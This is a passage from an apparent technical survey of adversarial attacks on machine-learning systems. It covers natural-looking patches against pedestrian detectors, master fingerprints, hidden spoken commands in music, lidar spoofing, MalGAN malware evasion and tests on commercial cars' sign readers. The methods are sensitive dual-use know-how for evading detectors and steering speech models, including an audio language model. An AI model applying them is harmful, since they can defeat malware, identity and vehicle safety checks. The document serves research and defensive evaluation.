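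The table gives mean average precision on photographs of pedestrians, again counting the detector's output without a patch as 100%. Hu and colleagues made a separate dog patch for each detector, while the patch by Thys and colleagues is the same in every row.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Dog patch made for that detector | Patch by Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66% | 12.06% | 2.13% |
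| YOLOv3 | 74.17% | 34.93% | 22.51% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52% | 10.02% | 8.74% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52% | 22.63% | 12.89% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74% | 8.67% | 3.25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54% | 42.47% | 39.41% |

The unconstrained patch was stronger in every row, although Thys and colleagues had computed it for only one of these detectors. The gap widened when a dog patch had to transfer to another detector. The dog patch made for YOLOv2 left YOLOv4 with a score of 50.56%, while the older patch left it with 12.89%. Looking natural therefore weakened the attack moderately on the detector the attacker knew and much more on others.

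In surveys of 24 participants each, 62.5% to 75% rated the individual dog patches shown in the results as natural, compared with 8.3% for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 100% for a real photograph of a dog. Hu and colleagues think some trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector is inevitable, because a detector has already learned to ignore most variations in ordinary pictures.

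The patches also worked poorly when viewing conditions changed. When the test combined simulated shifts, tilts, creases, blur and occlusion, a patch optimised without these changes left YOLOv4-tiny with a score of 63.37%, making it little more effective than a plain grey patch under easier conditions. Including the changes in the optimisation lowered the score only to 60.44%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator cannot produce an image that works under all these conditions.

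For a physical test, they printed a 40 by 30 cm patch on a T-shirt. The wearer stood about 2 metres from the camera beside someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors, but detected the other person every time. They did not test a shirt with an ordinary dog picture, so some of the drop in detection may come from wearing any large print.

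A patch's size affects the attack as much as its pattern does. In digital tests on the same detector, Hu and colleagues shrank a patch relative to the person, and the detector's score rose from 1.64% at a scale of 0.3 to 17.27% at 0.2 and 74.60% at 0.1. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare if their patches differ in size.

The choice of generator limits the attack too. Patches from a generator of anime faces left YOLOv4-tiny with scores of 34% to 40%, far above the 8.67% for the dog patch. *AdvART* (2023), which presents a competing method, argues that such patches can show only what the GAN learned to draw and do not always look natural. However, natural-looking patches are not always weaker than those from other methods. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the TnT attack, which searches the outputs of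 a generator of flower pictures. Its patches succeeded against an image classifier up to three times as often as those of LaVAN, an earlier attack that was not limited to a generator's outputs.

### From GANs to diffusion models

A GAN may suffer from *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of picture, leaving an attacker less variety to search. To train a *diffusion model*, software adds random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. A *latent* diffusion model does this on compressed codes, and a decoder turns the final code into a picture.

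By 2023 researchers were using diffusion models instead of GANs to make adversarial patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model trained on natural images and cites mode collapse as a reason to move away from GANs. It claims higher-quality and more varied images than those of Hu and colleagues. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) uses a latent diffusion model and reports more natural-looking patches that remained competitive in digital and physical tests. Because it does not claim that the patches were also stronger, the better generator did not clearly remove the trade-off that Hu and colleagues describe.

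GANs still suit attacks that must try many codes, because a GAN produces a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model generally needs many. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) attacks detectors as black boxes by searching a GAN's codes with an evolution strategy, which estimates a search direction from the scores of many trial patches. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers. It keeps a population of codes, turns them into pictures with a GAN that accepts a chosen class, and evolves the population towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. It also requires the attacks to differ from one another, which makes them more useful for testing a model than repeats of the same error.

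### A fingerprint that matches many people

A phone's fingerprint sensor is often too small to record a whole print, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if a new print matches any of them. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) used a GAN to make prints that each match many people.

A generator was first trained on real partial fingerprints. An evolution strategy then drew batches of 100-number codes, which the generator turned into prints. VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, compared each print with 12 partial prints from every person in a training set. Each print's score was the number of people it matched at least once, and the evolution strategy drew its next batch closer to the codes that had scored well. Each print took three days to evolve.

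Results depend on the matcher's *false match rate*, the probability that it accepts two prints from different fingers. The matcher compares a print 12 times per person, so even an ordinary print matches a larger share of people than this rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 12 independent comparisons would give at least one match with probability 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. The table shows this probability at three settings, alongside the share of people matched in a test set that the search had not used. The earlier MasterPrint was a list of fingerprint features, not an image.

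| False match rate | Ordinary print (calculated) | Earlier MasterPrint | DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.60% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 33.40% | 76.67% |

At the middle setting, which Bontrager and colleagues consider realistic, the print matched about 19 times as many people as an ordinary one would. The same type of print transferred less well to other matchers. At this setting, it matched 2.78% of people on Bozorth3, an older free matcher, and 3.61% on Innovatrics, a commercial one. Bontrager and colleagues say it did around 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3, but that appears to compare 12 chances to match with one. After allowing for the 12 chances, the advantage is two to three times.

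A DeepMasterPrint fits the broader definition of an unrestricted adversarial example if a human examiner would reject the matches, even though it is not a perturbation of anyone's fingerprint. The print belongs to no one, so the correct answer is "no match" for every person. Bontrager and colleagues did not ask examiners, and a partial print may contain too little detail for an examiner to be sure. The attack also depends on a weakness of small sensors as well as a quirk of the matcher. All of these tests were digital, and an attacker at a phone would still have to make the image into an artificial fingertip.

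### Generated faces and deepfakes

Whether a generated face is an adversarial example depends on what the identity check tests. If the check compares the face with a photograph of the victim, then, as with the bank's video check, the face is an adversarial example only if the model reports a match that a person would reject. *AdvFaces* (2019) trains a GAN to attack face recognition, either to impersonate a chosen person or to conceal an identity, and needs only one photograph of the target.

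A fraudster might also invent a face and put it on a false passport. When he presents the same face at the identity check, the model correctly matches it to the passport photograph. The false document causes the error, so the face is not an adversarial example.

A deepfake meant for human viewers, such as a fabricated video of a politician, is not in itself an adversarial example. It may come from the same kind of generator, but it deceives people and doesn't require a model to make a mistake. It becomes an adversarial example as well if its maker alters it until an automatic deepfake detector accepts it as authentic. Because human viewers may also be fooled, a test of the detector has to use the file's known origin, rather than human judgment, as the correct answer.

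## Attacks on sound, lidar and software

Microphones and lidars record the physical world, as cameras do, so an attacker can alter either what they record or the recording itself. Malware detectors read a program's file directly, without a sensor, but the author of a malicious program often has less control over the model's input than someone who uploads a picture.

### Perturbations in a sound file

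A sound file is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech, and an attacker can perturb them in the same way as the pixels of an image. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser whose parameters they knew. They paired each of 100 recordings with ten wrong sentences, and in every attempt DeepSpeech's transcription matched the chosen sentence exactly.

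They measured the size of the perturbation by comparing its peak with the recording's:

20 · log₁₀( max |δ| / max |x| )

The mean was −31 decibels (dB), meaning the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the recording's. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech took a louder perturbation, at −20 dB, while making it transcribe nothing took less than −45 dB. A single FGSM step could not produce a chosen sentence, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the recogniser's strongly nonlinear processing of sound. The linear explanation of adversarial noise therefore fits sound less well than images.

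None of these examples still worked when played through a loudspeaker. Surviving even MP3 compression required a special version, which Carlini and Wagner computed with a straight-through estimator. Its distortion was about 15 dB larger, or five to six times the amplitude.

### What a room does to sound

A perturbation that relies on an exact balance between tones may work with the microphone in one position and fail a hand's breadth away, because reflections from walls and furniture strengthen some tones and weaken others. Suppose one reflection reaches the microphone at half the strength of the sound coming directly from the loudspeaker, after travelling 3.43 metres farther. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the reflection arrives 10 milliseconds late. A tone of 1,000 hertz completes exactly ten cycles in that time, so the reflection reinforces the direct sound and raises the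 tone's strength from 1 to 1.5. A tone of 1,050 hertz completes ten and a half cycles, so the reflection opposes the direct sound and lowers the tone's strength to 0.5. If the microphone moves and the extra path grows by 17 centimetres, the 1,000-hertz tone becomes the weaker of the two and the 1,050-hertz tone the stronger.

A room's *impulse response* is what a microphone records there after a very short click. It shows the delay and strength of every reflection. Software simulates the room by adding up copies of a sound, each delayed and weakened to match a reflection. This is called convolution. Each value in the simulated recording is a weighted sum of values in the original audio file, so backpropagation works through an echo as it does through a rotation. An attacker can sample impulse responses from many rooms, just as expectation over transformation samples viewpoints.

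Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, collected 615 recorded impulse responses and looked for the perturbation v that minimises

E[ J( h ∗ (x + B(v)) + w, y* ) + λ‖v‖ ]

Here x is a clip of music, y* the target phrase, h a randomly chosen impulse response and ∗ convolution. B is a filter that keeps only frequencies from 1,000 to 4,000 hertz, where playback caused less distortion. w is random noise that represents background sound and imperfect equipment, and λ sets the penalty for a loud perturbation.

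They attacked DeepSpeech physically in two ways. In one, a loudspeaker played the clip half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. In the other, they broadcast the clip by FM to a portable radio and recorded the radio's sound. For each, the table lists the quietest perturbations that produced the exact phrase in all ten plays. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the music with that of the perturbation, so a higher number means a quieter attack. The last column gives the share of 25 listeners who noticed anything abnormal.

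| Music | Target phrase | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% |

The perturbation has about 5% of the music's power at 13.4 dB and about 95% at 0.2 dB. Even so, no listener made out a target phrase unaided, and at most 8% picked the right one from a list of eight.

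The perfect success rate somewhat overstates the attack's reliability. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each and chose the best based on those same plays. A version that worked 90% of the time would still succeed in all 20 plays about once in eight tries.

They also tested the simulation with each part removed. Without the filter or without the noise, they found no version of "hello world" that worked through the air. Without the impulse responses they found one, but its perturbation was more than twice as powerful as the music, and 22 to 36 times as powerful as the perturbations made with impulse responses. The impulse responses therefore mainly made the attack quieter. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) avoids collecting recordings by calculating impulse responses from a room's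 dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

### Newer speech models

Recent models that translate speech or answer questions about it remain vulnerable. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that speech translation systems translate instrumental music into sentences. They used a music-generating diffusion model and adjusted its starting noise, chords and beat until a translation system returned an insult such as "Are you insane?". The attack was white-box, and an attempt succeeded if the translation was close enough in meaning to the target.

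Nine of ten pieces succeeded as digital files against Seamless Large, a leading translation model, with English as the output language. For the physical test, the researchers added simulated echo, speech and noise to the optimisation and placed a loudspeaker 50 centimetres from a microphone in a small room. In this setup, 31 of 60 tests (52%) succeeded. The drop from 90% does not cleanly measure the gap between digital and physical attacks, because the pieces differed and the 60 tests used only six of them. Across two models, two recording devices and up to six languages, 667 of 1,200 tests (56%) succeeded.

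In the same experiments, digital processing weakened attacks even when the audio was never played aloud. Faint perturbations added to speech files succeeded in 52 of 60 cases, but in only 27 after MP3 compression, 21 after a reduction to 12,000 samples a second, and 12 after rounding to 8 bits. A video site may apply any of these steps to a file that an attacker uploads.

Carlini and Wagner left open whether one perturbation could work on any recording. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) report one that works across inputs and speakers against Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Computing it requires access only to the part of the system that encodes the sound.

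Researchers usually test attacks through the air at very short range. For *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), researchers recorded attacks on systems that identify people by voice, using three kinds of loudspeaker and three kinds of recording device. They recorded in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, to keep out the noise that a real attacker would have to overcome.

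### False echoes and crafted shapes

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its return. The pulse travels to the object and back, so

distance = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the delay. A return after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. The result is a cloud of points, one for each return. If an attacker's laser reaches the sensor after 67 nanoseconds instead, the lidar may record a point at 10 metres, where there is nothing. If the sensor keeps the false return in place of the real one, the real point disappears, and enough missing points can hide an object.

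The attacker controls only part of the point cloud, because his equipment limits how many points he can place. He also has to hit a small sensor that may be moving. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an early version of the attack, and *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, calls the aiming it requires highly impractical on the road. When the researchers behind the 2019 attack added recorded false points to real road scans, the driving software Baidu Apollo reported no obstacle, and random patterns of points did no better. They then used optimisation to choose the points, as attackers do with images.

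Sun, Cao and Chen (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found a weakness that attackers can exploit without access to the model. A solid car blocks the laser, which determines where points can appear in front of and behind it. The models did not check for these patterns, and attackers could make them detect a fake vehicle in about 80% of attempts on average. Adding a check for the patterns cut the success rate to 5.5%.

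According to *SoK*, the 2025 review of sensor attacks on vehicles, removing an object from a car's lidar data leads to a collision only if the attacker spoofs the lidar continuously and the car prioritizes its lidar over its other sensors.

An attacker can fool a lidar detector without a laser by using an object with a crafted shape. The lidar measures the object's surface correctly, but the model misinterprets the resulting points. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) simulated a lidar scanning an object on a car's roof and adjusted the object's shape until the detector's confidence in the car fell. Such an object doesn't have to be aimed and can affect every lidar that passes. However, it can produce points only where it has a surface, while an attacker with a laser can make them appear in empty air.

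*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a road test of a 3D-printed object whose shape was optimised over many positions and orientations. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. It also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, but the higher miss rate for the printed object shows that its shape mattered.

Mirrors fall between the two kinds of attack because the attacker transmits nothing, but the lidar still measures false positions. A mirror deflects the lidar's own pulses, so the sensor may miss the mirror and record whatever the pulses hit as if it lay straight ahead. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirror-like surfaces both to add and to remove objects, and disrupted object detection in Autoware, another driving system.

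A sparse cluster of false lidar points that only the model identifies as a car is an adversarial example. If an attacker could place enough points to draw a complete car, the result would not be one, because a person looking at the recorded cloud would see a car too. The fault would then lie in the measurement, as it does when tape displaces a sensor's whole view.

The same reservation applies to attacks on *scan matching*, in which a self-driving car finds its position by looking for the place on a stored map where the current scan fits best. This is usually a geometric calculation that involves no trained model. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a method for choosing where to place the spoofing laser so that the fit goes wrong. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, the method caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular algorithms tested.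 Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that conventional spoofing often fails in streets and buildings with many distinctive features, where false points that change over time work considerably better.

### Malware as a list of ones and zeros

Many malware detectors first turn a program into a *feature vector*. One entry might be 1 if the program calls a certain operating-system function, such as the one that writes a file, and 0 if it does not. An attacker can easily compute which entries to flip, but to attack a victim he needs a program that produces the new vector and still does its harm. If he deletes the call that writes files, for example, a program that depends on it will break.

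*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) presents MalGAN, a GAN-based attack that adds features to malware without removing any. Its generator takes a 160-entry malware vector m and ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of m. Numbers above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. The final vector has a 1 wherever m or the rounded output has a 1. In a four-entry example, if m is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the generator outputs (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1), the result is (1, 1, 0, 1).

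In MalGAN, the attacker knows which features the target detector uses, but not its parameters. MalGAN replaces the usual discriminator with a surrogate of the target, which keeps learning from the target's classifications, as in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation. The generator learns to lower the surrogate's estimated probability that a feature vector is malware.

Hu and Tan tested six kinds of detector on data from 180,000 programs. Before the attack, the detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the malware in the test set. Afterward they caught at most 0.19%, or at most 2.11% when attacker and defender had trained on separate data. Retraining one detector on the altered vectors raised its detection rate to 100%, but retraining MalGAN brought the rate back to zero. Ten rounds of retraining the detector and then MalGAN ended the same way.

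These figures describe vectors, and Hu and Tan do not report building or running any altered programs. The generator's loss does not penalise the number of added calls, so some vectors may describe programs that call an implausible share of the 160 functions.

### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The *problem space* contains the objects, such as programs, and the *feature space* contains the vectors the model works on. A function φ turns an object z into its vector x. For software, φ usually cannot be differentiated, or inverted to turn a vector back into a program.

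A real change must also meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make it automatically, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and it must survive ordinary processing such as the removal of unused code. Meeting them alters features that the attacker never meant to touch. If T is the change made to the object and δ the perturbation he wanted, the model receives

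φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for these *side-effect features*. Suppose a linear detector gives a program a score of +3 and labels anything above zero as malware. Adding a feature with a weight of −4 should lower the score to −1. But if the code that provides the feature also needs a permission with a weight of +2, the score is +1 and the detector still catches the program.

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore worked with real Android apps. They copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, arranged so that the added code never runs, and estimated each piece's side effects beforehand. With full knowledge of two detectors, they got every app past both. This result counts only malware that the detector had originally caught and leaves out apps on which their editing tool crashed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter. They checked that the altered apps still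 installed and started, but could not test every function.

One of the two detectors was designed to force an attacker to change more features, and it did. But the apps altered to fool it differed little in size or complexity from those that fooled the ordinary detector. The number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort, much as ε is a poor measure of the effort a sticker attack takes.

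### Computed in one space, carried out in another

The distinction between feature space and problem space also applies to attacks on sensors. An optimiser computes a waveform, a set of points or an image, which the attacker then reproduces with a loudspeaker, a laser or a printer. The model receives the intended perturbation plus changes the attacker did not choose. Image files are easier to attack because the attacker can change any pixel without altering anything else.

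Whether an attack is converted to a physical or a digital form is a poor guide to how much the conversion weakens it. Printing and scanning barely weakened the white-box max-norm attack on the ballot classifier CaiT, whereas rounding a sound file to 8 bits undid most of the attacks on speech translation. An altered malware feature vector may not correspond to any working program.

Attackers can test a digital attack more reliably in advance than a physical one. A malware author who knows how the detector extracts features can compute the program's feature vector and adjust the program before release, and the vector will be the same on every victim's computer. An attacker who uses a loudspeaker can test the sound in his own room but not in the victim's, where the acoustics may differ.

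In either case, only a test in the second space measures the attack, and even that test can leave out part of the attacker's aim. A packet that evades the detector is useless to the attacker if it no longer works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that evaluations of existing attacks which alter real network packets don't check whether the traffic still does its harm.

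## Whether physical attacks threaten deployed systems

By early 2017, researchers had fooled image classifiers with printed noise and face recognisers with printed glasses, mostly at short range and from a steady viewpoint. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that these results gave makers of self-driving cars little reason for concern. Their argument, with additions by later writers, has three premises:

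- Printing and photographing a pattern weakens it.
- A moving camera sees the pattern from many distances and angles, and the pattern works from only a few of them.
- A product combines many frames, and often several sensors and rules, before it acts.

If these hold, a high success rate on single images is weak evidence of harm. Researchers have since tested all three.

### The 2017 experiments

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the pictures to the sign, and computed adversarial versions with three methods: FGSM, the basic iterative method, and L-BFGS, the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. They allowed large, visible changes to make the attacks more likely to succeed. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a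 real sign.

The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected. The researchers generated 100 signs to attack YOLO and 30 to attack a separate traffic-sign classifier.

| Signs computed against | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None | 65% | 28% |
| YOLO | FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| YOLO | Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
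| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier | Basic iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The iterative attack on YOLO more than halved detection at 0.5 metres. It made no difference at 1.5 metres, but YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left to prevent. The FGSM signs computed against the classifier worked better from farther away, where the number detected fell from about nine in thirty to two. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns on those signs. They therefore claim that each pattern works best at a particular distance, and that a car passes through that distance quickly.

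They also fixed larger prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the prints. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others. They concluded that a car could still identify the sign by taking a rolling majority vote over recent frames, though they did not build or test this.

Nobody had optimised these signs for changing views. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it disturbed all of the detector's outputs when only the stop-sign score mattered. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. The 3D-printed turtle and the stop-sign stickers soon showed that this was possible against classifiers. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017),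 by members of the same group, described physical objects that fool both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, using a method that needed large perturbations. This refuted the claim, made five months earlier, that physical attacks on detectors do not work. It did not refute the weaker claim that such attacks seldom matter in practice.

### Printing and placement

The ballot experiments showed that printing can make one attack completely ineffective while barely weakening another. According to a 2026 study of aerial images, printing may also change which attack is strongest.

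In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee attacked a version of YOLOv3 trained to detect cars from above. They tested one patch on the car's roof and another design made of three long strips on the ground around the car. They optimised both to lower the detector's objectness score. For the physical tests, they recorded cars in a side street with cameras about 40 metres up.

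| Pattern | Drop in objectness, files | Mean average precision, files | Objectness remaining, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% | 100% |
| Optimised roof patch | 72.6% | 6.0% | 20–34% |
| Optimised strips | 85.5% | 7.5% | 43% and 75% |
| Random roof patch | 29.1% | 20.0% | – |
| Random strips | 20.7% | 27.3% | – |

The strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch did in digital images, but less outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips must be positioned exactly relative to the car, and that shadows, small placement errors and a shifting viewpoint disrupt this. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

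The reversal also depends on the measure. By mean average precision, the roof patch was already slightly ahead in the tests on digital files. The choice of measure also affects another of Woo and Lee's conclusions, that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation does not help the attacker. Objectness generally supports this conclusion, but in all six comparisons the detector had lower mean average precision against the patches optimised with weather, which contradicts it.

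The physical results have three further limitations. They may not be new measurements, because their table cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. They include no random patch, although in the digital tests a random roof patch alone reduced precision from 56% to 20%. They are also average scores, which do not show how often the detector missed the car. A patch that lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.3 hides the car from a detector with a threshold of 0.5 but not from one with a threshold of 0.25.

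Even so, the roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by 66% to 80% in that street, viewed from a height of 40 metres. Results varied more in a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, where the reduction ranged from 25% to 79%. Printing and distance weaken many patterns, but a large, coarse one can still work.

### The views from which a patch works

Testing a patch from thousands of positions with a real camera takes too long and is dangerous on a road. Many researchers therefore paste the patch into photographs and rotate, shrink or skew it. These edits can keep the pattern legible at angles where a real print would be almost edge-on.

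Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene* (May 2026) places the patch in a three-dimensional copy of a real scene instead:

1. The evaluator photographs the scene from many sides without the patch. Software turns the photographs into a cloud of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It can then draw the scene from any camera position.
2. An existing attack computes a patch for one chosen photograph, the *anchor view*.
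3. The software adds the patch to the cloud. It recolours blobs that already lie on the object's surface and adds new ones for the fine detail. The new blobs have to stay close to a plane fitted to that surface, so the patch cannot float in front of the object.
4. The software checks other views, for which no picture of the patch exists, to make sure that nothing outside the patch has changed.
5. It draws the scene from new positions and runs the target model on each picture.

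To validate the method, Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They then rendered the same views by computer. An attempt succeeded if the image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The table gives success rates.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
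| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

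AdvScene's main result is 99.30% agreement with the real photographs, compared with 93.54% for pasted patches. Each figure is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, which for AdvScene are 45.96% and 45.26%. The figures do not measure whether the method predicts the outcome for a given picture. Agreement would be 100% even if the real patch worked in 45 of 100 views and the simulation predicted success in 45 different ones. In individual rows of the table, AdvScene's agreement ranges from 82.5% to 99.8%.

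AdvScene improves most clearly on the pasted patch in close views from the side, where the pasted patch seemed to succeed 60% of the time and the real one almost never did. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the attack's success by 15 to 17 points, and the pasted patch gave a more accurate estimate. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on near and medium distances. This is a serious limitation for driving, because a car has to read most signs from farther away.

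They then tested fixed patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 computed views of each. Targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera turned, moved sideways or changed its distance. Tilting the camera about its own axis had little effect because the patch kept its size and shape in the picture. Attacks that only had to remove the correct label, or hide the object from a detector, tolerated more movement, but movement weakened them too. In the driving scenes the range was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so only a shift in one direction turns the patch away from the camera. Larger patches succeeded more often but failed outside roughly the same range.

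This supports the second premise of the sceptical argument, with a qualification. When Yuan and Zhang removed expectation over transformation from the attack, the patches had almost no success across the range of views. With strong transformations, the patches worked over a much wider range, and nearly all of the improvement came from simulating changes of position and perspective. Simulating blur and poor image quality did almost nothing by itself. Lu and colleagues tested signs made without any of these transformations, so the signs' failures on the road are unsurprising.

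The narrow range is also partly due to the patches Yuan and Zhang chose, which are flat and start from a single photograph. Athalye and colleagues optimised their 3D-printed turtle over views from all sides, and the classifier mislabelled it from most of them. An attack that covers an object's whole surface fails from fewer angles than a sticker does.

### How many frames become one decision

Lu and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote across frames. The same per-frame success rate can lead to a very different result if the car combines frames by another rule.

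Suppose a car has nine chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds independently in each with probability p. If the car decides by majority vote, the attacker hides the sign when the car misses it at least five times. Now suppose the car instead stores any sign it detects once. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed all nine times, which has probability p⁹. To make the car accept a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁹.

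| Success per chance | Sign hidden, majority vote | Sign hidden, memory | False sign accepted, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | about 0% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 38.7% | about 100% |
| 99% | about 100% | 91.4% | about 100% |

A patch that hides a sign in 90% of frames defeats the vote almost every time but usually fails against the car with a memory. For a false sign, a success rate of 10% is often enough. Real frames are not independent, because pictures taken a moment apart are nearly the same, so a patch that works or fails at one distance tends to do the same for several frames in a row. The table therefore indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size.

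Before researchers had examined these rules in commercial cars, *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reported that tracking an object from frame to frame makes an attack harder. Attacks still succeeded when carefully made examples reliably fooled the detector.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes speed-limit signs that consistently fooled the sign reader in a commercial car during real driving. The signs were made without access to the reader's model. One vulnerable product doesn't show how common the weakness is, so researchers had to test several cars with several attacks.

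In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested physical attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. All four models come from the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to name the models, and refer to them as C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

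They chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from detectors and transferred to other models. One was RP2, the method behind the stop-sign stickers, and the others were SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. They computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and stuck the printed patches on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. With five combinations of car and sign, this gave 30 tests, and they ran each one three times.

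An attempt succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need to see a stop sign on the display before the car passes the sign, and a speed limit at the moment the car passes it.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful tests on C2's stop-sign reader | Successful tests on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
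| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |

Two of the 30 tests (6.67%) succeeded, both in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks were transferred to other models. Those published rates also did not predict how the attacks would rank in these tests. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest published rate, but the version computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2.

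A result of "0 of 3" is weak evidence that a car is safe, because an attack that works 63% of the time still fails three times in a row in about one case out of twenty. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that the attacks do not work in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. Their estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

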